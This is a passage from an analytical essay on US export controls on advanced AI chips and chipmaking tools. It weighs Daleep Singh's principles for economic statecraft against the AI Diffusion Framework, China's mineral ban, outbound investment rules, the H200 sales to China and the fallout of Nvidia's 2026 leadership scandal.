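Coordination with allies worked best on chipmaking tools. The United States acted alone in October 2022, but in January 2023 it reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands, and both countries restricted exports of advanced tools later that year. The December 2024 rules relied on those national controls and exempted most direct shipments from the two countries. The deal supports Singh's principle, but it was not his work, since he was at PGIM when the three governments made it. When he described a possible semiconductor coalition in November 2023, he also named South Korea and Taiwan, which the December 2024 rules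 left off the exempt list.

The Framework got a worse reception in Europe. It put ten of the European Union's 27 members in the top group and left the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, with quotas. Most of the 17 were NATO allies. They also belonged to a single market in which goods normally cross borders without customs checks, so a limit that applied in Poland but not in Germany was awkward. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said on the day of the announcement that they were concerned, and that it was in America's own interest for the EU to buy advanced AI chips without limits.

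The administration had reasonable grounds for ranking countries. It had chosen the top group for their strong export controls as well as their friendship, so that chips sold there would not leak to China. Other countries could double their quotas by signing an agreement, and small orders needed no licence. One senior official argued that the rule would speed up data-centre construction, because even modest orders had often faced long delays. But Singh wanted allies to act together partly so that a measure would look like collective defence, and the Commission was unlikely to see a rule that split the EU in two as collective defence.

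### China's mineral ban

China responded to the December 2024 rules within a day. On 3 December its commerce ministry banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in products such as chips, infrared optics and ammunition. It also barred people in other countries from passing Chinese supplies on to American buyers, much as American controls apply to goods resold through third countries. China had required licences for gallium and germanium exports since 2023, so the ban continued an exchange of restrictions that was already under way.

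Six weeks later, the White House text of Singh's speech still listed critical minerals among the chokepoints that China had "untapped potential" to exploit. By then China had tapped some of it. (Singh left minerals out when he read the list aloud, though he ended it with "and so on".)

The second principle requires officials to weigh the downsides in advance, so the ban alone doesn't show that the December rules broke it. A government can foresee retaliation and still decide that the measure is worthwhile. The White House responded that the ban showed why the United States and its partners should move critical supply chains away from China. No public account shows whether anyone estimated the effect of a mineral ban before 2 December.

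Singh's own remarks give some reason for doubt. He praised the economists who study sanctions at the State Department and the Treasury, but said the government could not simulate a long exchange of sanctions, export controls and tariffs with a major economy, allowing for substitutes and each side's weak points. "That we don't have," he said. His second principle requires something close to this ability. If the government lacked it in January 2025, it is hard to see how the principle could have guided the December rules more than roughly.

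Limited funding was part of the problem. BIS asked Congress for $222 million for the 2024 fiscal year, according to War on the Rocks, while the Defense Department asked for $842 billion.

### Is a worldwide rule still a small yard?

In 2023 Sullivan denied that the United States was imposing a technology blockade on China and said it was restricting only "a narrow slice" of advanced technology (South China Morning Post, *Washington's new China narrative is meant to reassure the world economy*, 2023). The Framework is harder to judge by that standard, because it covered fairly few technologies, namely advanced AI chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models, but applied to the whole world. Oracle's Glueck called it "wildly overbroad", while the administration stressed that most orders would fall under the exemption for small buyers. Both could be right, since a few very large orders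 can account for most of the chips.

The dispute matters for Singh's first principle because officials can judge whether a yard is the right size only if they know its purpose. Sullivan gave reporters two purposes for the Framework: to protect and extend America's lead in AI, and to spread the benefits of American AI around the world. A quota on Poland or India serves the first but somewhat hinders the second, and neither gives officials a way to judge when the restrictions have gone far enough. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the Biden team's wider aim as "preserving U.S. advantages while avoiding war", which has the same difficulty.

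In 2023, Singh told his Japanese audience that governments should not use economic weapons to create commercial advantage, a principle he left out of his farewell speech. The White House fact sheet for the Framework said that the world's AI should run on American rails, and the rule gave large American cloud companies far more room abroad than it gave to most countries' own firms. The administration's main reason was probably that it trusted those companies to guard the chips, but a government in the middle group could understandably have seen a commercial motive.

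The Framework was more flexible than its critics acknowledged. It loosened the rules for small orders while tightening them for large ones, and it exempted closed models once an open model had overtaken them. The long comment period also gave the next administration an easy way to change it.

### Changing a decision and denying a capability

The principles fit poorly partly because Singh developed them from sanctions, which are usually meant to change what someone does. The third principle is entirely about the target's decisions, and the first is that people under sanctions should know what they did, so that they can get the penalty lifted by behaving differently. Chip controls mostly don't work like this. BIS wanted China to have fewer advanced chips and less ability to make them, whatever Beijing decided, and it offered no list of steps that would end the controls. CNAS (2026), a Washington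 think tank's study of 20 cases of American economic pressure, classifies technology denial separately from modern sanctions.

Under Singh's first principle, a measure may aim to deter a target, to "degrade its capabilities", or both. One of his stated aims for the 2022 sanctions was to weaken Russia over the medium term. The chip controls were meant to limit China's capabilities, a purpose he accepted, so it would be unfair to fault them for failing to change Xi Jinping's mind.

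China's decisions still matter under a policy of denial, because China can decide to make the chips it can't buy. Hedging is a side effect of sanctions that makes them less effective over time, but it can directly defeat the purpose of chip controls if the loss of American chips gives Chinese firms the customers and state money they need to catch up. The Treasury raised roughly this objection in 2021, as did industry in 2024. Supporters of the controls answered that advanced chips are so hard to make, and computing power so important to AI, that even a delay is very valuable.

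None of the five principles provides a way to settle this. Singh came closer in November 2023, when he suggested asking whether the United States would be better off ten years later for having used export controls.

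## What became of the rules, and what has Singh said since leaving office?

Congress turned the outbound investment rule into law in December 2025. The memory and tool controls are still in force. The AI Diffusion Framework never took full effect, and the Trump administration later let Nvidia sell China a chip that Biden's rules had blocked. Singh, who now works for the investment firm PGIM, has publicly criticized that sale.

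### The Framework and its replacement

In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Framework and would write a replacement, which took eighteen months. In the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it was unclear which parts of the rule still applied, since some had only restated earlier guidance. On 19 November 2026, BIS formally removed most of the Framework, including the control on model weights, but kept a provision that extends US jurisdiction over foreign-made AI chips to shipments anywhere in the world.

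The new rule targets Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries' data centres instead of buying them. It has no national quotas. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s, which would need more than a year to perform the 10^25 operations at which the outbound investment rule bans a deal. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer across several sites. Operators already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

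BIS also began to require licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thought buyers there might pass them on to China. Qualifying American companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, so the big American cloud companies keep some of the advantage the Framework gave them. Still, these requirements are much closer to a small yard than the Framework was, because they target one route to China and don't limit how many chips countries such as Poland can buy.

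The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The Treasury had been the most vocal opponent of chip controls in 2021.

### Outbound investment

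The outbound investment rule has fared best of the three. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defence bill, gave the programme a basis in statute on 18 December 2025, so a president can no longer end it by cancelling Biden's order. The Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months. The number may be small because American investors were already avoiding Chinese chip and AI firms, or because the exceptions covered most of what they wanted to do.

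The Treasury proposed a much stricter version of its outbound investment rules on 22 October 2026. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) compares the proposal with the current rule. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) describes the wider list of countries.

| Subject | Rule in force since January 2025 | October 2026 proposal |
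|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Ban or notice, depending on training computation and intended use | Ban, whatever the size of the model |
| Biotechnology | Not a covered sector | Ban across much of the field |
| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Also Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
| Americans running foreign firms | Must stay out of banned deals | Must also report notifiable deals they direct |

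The proposal would also ban investment in makers of HBM. It would exempt deals of $50,000 or less and many share purchases. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), the Treasury dropped the computing thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models. That worry is reasonable, but the ban without thresholds would also cover robots, self-driving cars and drones. Rhodium Group described the Treasury as "expanding the yard and raising the fence", which is almost exactly what Singh had predicted to his Japanese audience in 2023.

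Comments close on 7 December 2026, and the law requires a final rule by 13 March 2027.

### Did the memory and tool controls slow China down?

BIS has tried once to strengthen the system of listed companies that the December 2024 rules relied on. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, which would have made it harder for a listed chip factory to buy through a subsidiary. It suspended the change that November, shortly after Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

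The best evidence that the controls have had an effect comes from memory chips. China's two big memory companies, CXMT and YMTC, had a record year in 2026, but no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, according to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026). CXMT has come closest. In October it was preparing to produce HBM3E, an advanced generation of HBM, but only a little over 20 per cent of its chips were usable, according to a Reuters report relayed in ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026). EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026) put the figure at 20 to 30 per cent, compared with roughly 70 per cent at SK Hynix. At those rates, CXMT has to make 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of working ones.

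CXMT would probably have been behind the Korean companies in HBM even without controls, since HBM is difficult to make and they started years earlier. But the December 2024 rules restricted sales of the machines for making it. *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026) reports that CXMT, unable to buy those machines, was turning to a different kind of stacked memory. The controls probably account for some of the gap.

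There are signs of a shortage further along the supply chain too. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM for its AI chips. It also describes memory reaching China through Hong Kong and inside decoy processors. The decoys presumably exploit the gap that BIS left for memory already packaged with a weak processor. Downing reported that Huawei also ships HBM under its own name without identifying the manufacturer.

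This evidence does not show how many more AI processors China would have built with free access to Korean memory. Yields and smuggling are indirect evidence, and the smuggling also shows that the controls are being evaded. But a company that asks its customers to supply their own memory does not have plenty of it.

The delay may not last. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* described even small-scale production as a milestone that could ease one of the main constraints on Chinese AI chips. Chinese experts quoted by the state-run Global Times argued that tighter American restrictions would only encourage more innovation in China (Zhang 2026, *Nvidia CEO’s exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech*). CXMT's progress fits that view, but also the view that China would have developed these chips anyway and the controls made it slower and more expensive.

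### The decision to sell the H200

Nvidia's H200 has about the same processing power as the H100, with more and faster memory. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS began to review applications one by one, subject to security conditions. The government takes a share through a 25 per cent tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they have to enter the United States, where the tariff applies, before going to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government taxes the chips as imports.

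The United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

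The policy fit poorly with the December 2024 rules. The H200 includes HBM3E memory, so the government was letting Alibaba buy that memory as part of an American chip while stopping Huawei from buying it for Chinese chips. An official could defend this by saying it keeps China using American chips, which was roughly the argument for the whole policy.

### Singh's case against it

Singh set out his objections in the Statecraft interview, recorded on 14 January 2026, a day after the new policy came out. He said the United States had built a small yard with a high fence under Biden. He said Trump was making "a seismic error" by turning it into a "tolled drawbridge", a strategy of making money from the technology instead of containing it.

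Singh accepted that the deal "may sound clever", because the United States would tax China's AI growth, spend the money on American research, and tie Chinese developers to Nvidia. But he said that "lock-in is a myth", because China wanted H200s only until Huawei had something comparable, perhaps in late 2027. Until then, he argued, the sales would be helping a competitor.

He also thought China had offered too little for the chips, describing soybean purchases, a resumption of rare-earth supplies and a presidential trip to Beijing as "not very much". When his interviewer objected that rare earths were a pretty big deal, Singh agreed, but said that trading chips for minerals did not settle which side could endure more pain, and that Beijing believed it could. In the same interview he ranked American dominance in finance and technology above tariffs as a source of leverage, so he was bound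 to object to trading some of it away.

Singh also discussed the chip controls with Jake Sullivan, his former boss, on PGIM's podcast *The Outthinking Investor*. He called them one of the "guardrails" that "we built during our time in office", but again did not specify his own role. Sullivan argued that China has the energy, talent and money for advanced AI but lacks computing power, so selling it H200s fixes its one serious weakness. Singh added that American companies were already short of advanced chips, so each one sold to China was one they could not have. He wondered why the big American cloud companies had not complained more loudly. Sullivan suggested that they had alternatives to Nvidia and did not want to annoy David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy.

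### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had spent months lobbying for the sales. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Sullivan said Sacks had joined Huang in arguing for sales, and went through three arguments for the policy.

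Before the first controls in 2022, Huang had argued to Sullivan that Nvidia needs Chinese revenue to keep innovating. Nvidia was then worth about $380 billion and is now worth far more. Singh pointed out that China's share of its revenue had fallen from 25 per cent to about 5 per cent while total revenue soared. This looks like a good answer, because although Nvidia could surely have earned more with China, it has not been short of money for research.

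Another argument is that refusing to sell pushes China to build its own chips. Sullivan replied that Xi had made an independent chip industry a priority before Biden took office, and that China had put $150 billion into it. That shows China would have tried in any case, but losing Nvidia may still have made a difference, because a Chinese company that can buy an H200 has less reason to put up with a worse chip from Huawei.

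The argument about lock-in is stronger than Singh allowed. Engineers write their software for a particular family of chips, and switching is expensive. Every Nvidia sale can also deprive Huawei of a customer, and so of the money and experience it needs to improve. But Nvidia can take a sale from Huawei only if Huawei has unsold chips to offer. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, an H200 adds to China's total instead of replacing a Huawei chip. The memory shortage suggests that this was roughly the case in 2026, which supports Singh's position. Huang's argument would get stronger once Chinese firms could make enough HBM.

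One view in the Statecraft discussion was that the H200s on offer were too few to wipe out most of America's lead, and that selling them was better than selling Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in bulk.

### Has Beijing ordered a purge of American chips?

Singh's main evidence against lock-in was a 2022 Chinese government order called Document 79. He told Statecraft that it "legally mandated state-owned enterprises to purge US silicon by 2027". On the PGIM podcast he said that Beijing had ordered American chips out of critical infrastructure "as soon as possible", without mentioning the document or the 2027 deadline.

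The claim seems overstated. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal described Document 79 as an order for state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027. China is also trying to stop depending on American chips, but the order the Journal described was about software. The best-known buyers of H200s, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, are also not state-owned, so an order to state firms would not bind them.

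What Beijing did in 2026 supports him much better than the document does. It restricted imports of the H200 even though Chinese companies wanted more computing power. By November about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne, while several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. A government that was content to depend on Nvidia would have let the chips in. (The Hong Kong stockpile alone was about twelve times the quota that the Framework had set for Poland.)

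The same facts count against the other half of Singh's argument, though. He expected China to use H200s as a stopgap, but Beijing prevented most of them from being used that way. Either it was more confident in Huawei than he thought, or it was willing to accept slower AI development to protect Huawei's market. In both cases, the sales did less harm than he feared, at least up to November 2026, for reasons that had little to do with American policy.

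### A department for economic security

Singh has also continued to argue for a doctrine of economic statecraft. He wrote about it in *Foreign Affairs* in July 2025. In his farewell speech he had suggested a cabinet-level body for economic security, and that idea has since become a proposal for a Department of Economic Security.

In the autumn of 2026 the Treasury was proposing to ban investment in any Chinese AI developer, while Commerce had been approving sales of advanced chips to some of the largest. A single department responsible for both policies would have had to notice the conflict. But the president made the H200 decision, after a summit with Xi and lobbying by Huang, and a new department would have answered to the same president.

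In the Statecraft interview, Singh praised the Trump administration's deal with MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, though he wanted a portfolio of such investments rather than one national champion. He and Sullivan had begun to outline an American sovereign wealth fund towards the end of Biden's term. Such investments matter for chip policy because a country with its own rare earths would have less need to offer China H200s in exchange for them.

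### The Nvidia scandal of November 2026

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, after reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) described the former executive as a suspected agent of the Chinese government. Both this and the suspicion that Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China are allegations. Megaspeed said it took its obligations under US export law "extremely seriously".

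Nvidia changed course within days. On 17 November it set up a board committee on export controls and had its security and trade compliance teams report directly to it, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia creates 3-member export control panel as Jensen Huang exits* (2026). The same day Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Tariffs on those sales would have brought the government up to about $600 million.

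The government responded with the rule on rented computing, released three days after Huang left. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), also saw the scandal's influence in the rule but called it "long-awaited". Officials are unlikely to have written such a detailed rule in a few days, so the scandal probably affected its timing more than its content.

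Nvidia stopped the H200 sales, but the government did not withdraw its approval after the scandal, so a later chief executive could resume sales if Beijing agreed to let the chips in. Congress may still act. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify about the exports before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, according to Semblen's *Lutnick to testify publicly on Nvidia chip exports* (2026). He agreed to appear only after talk of a subpoena.
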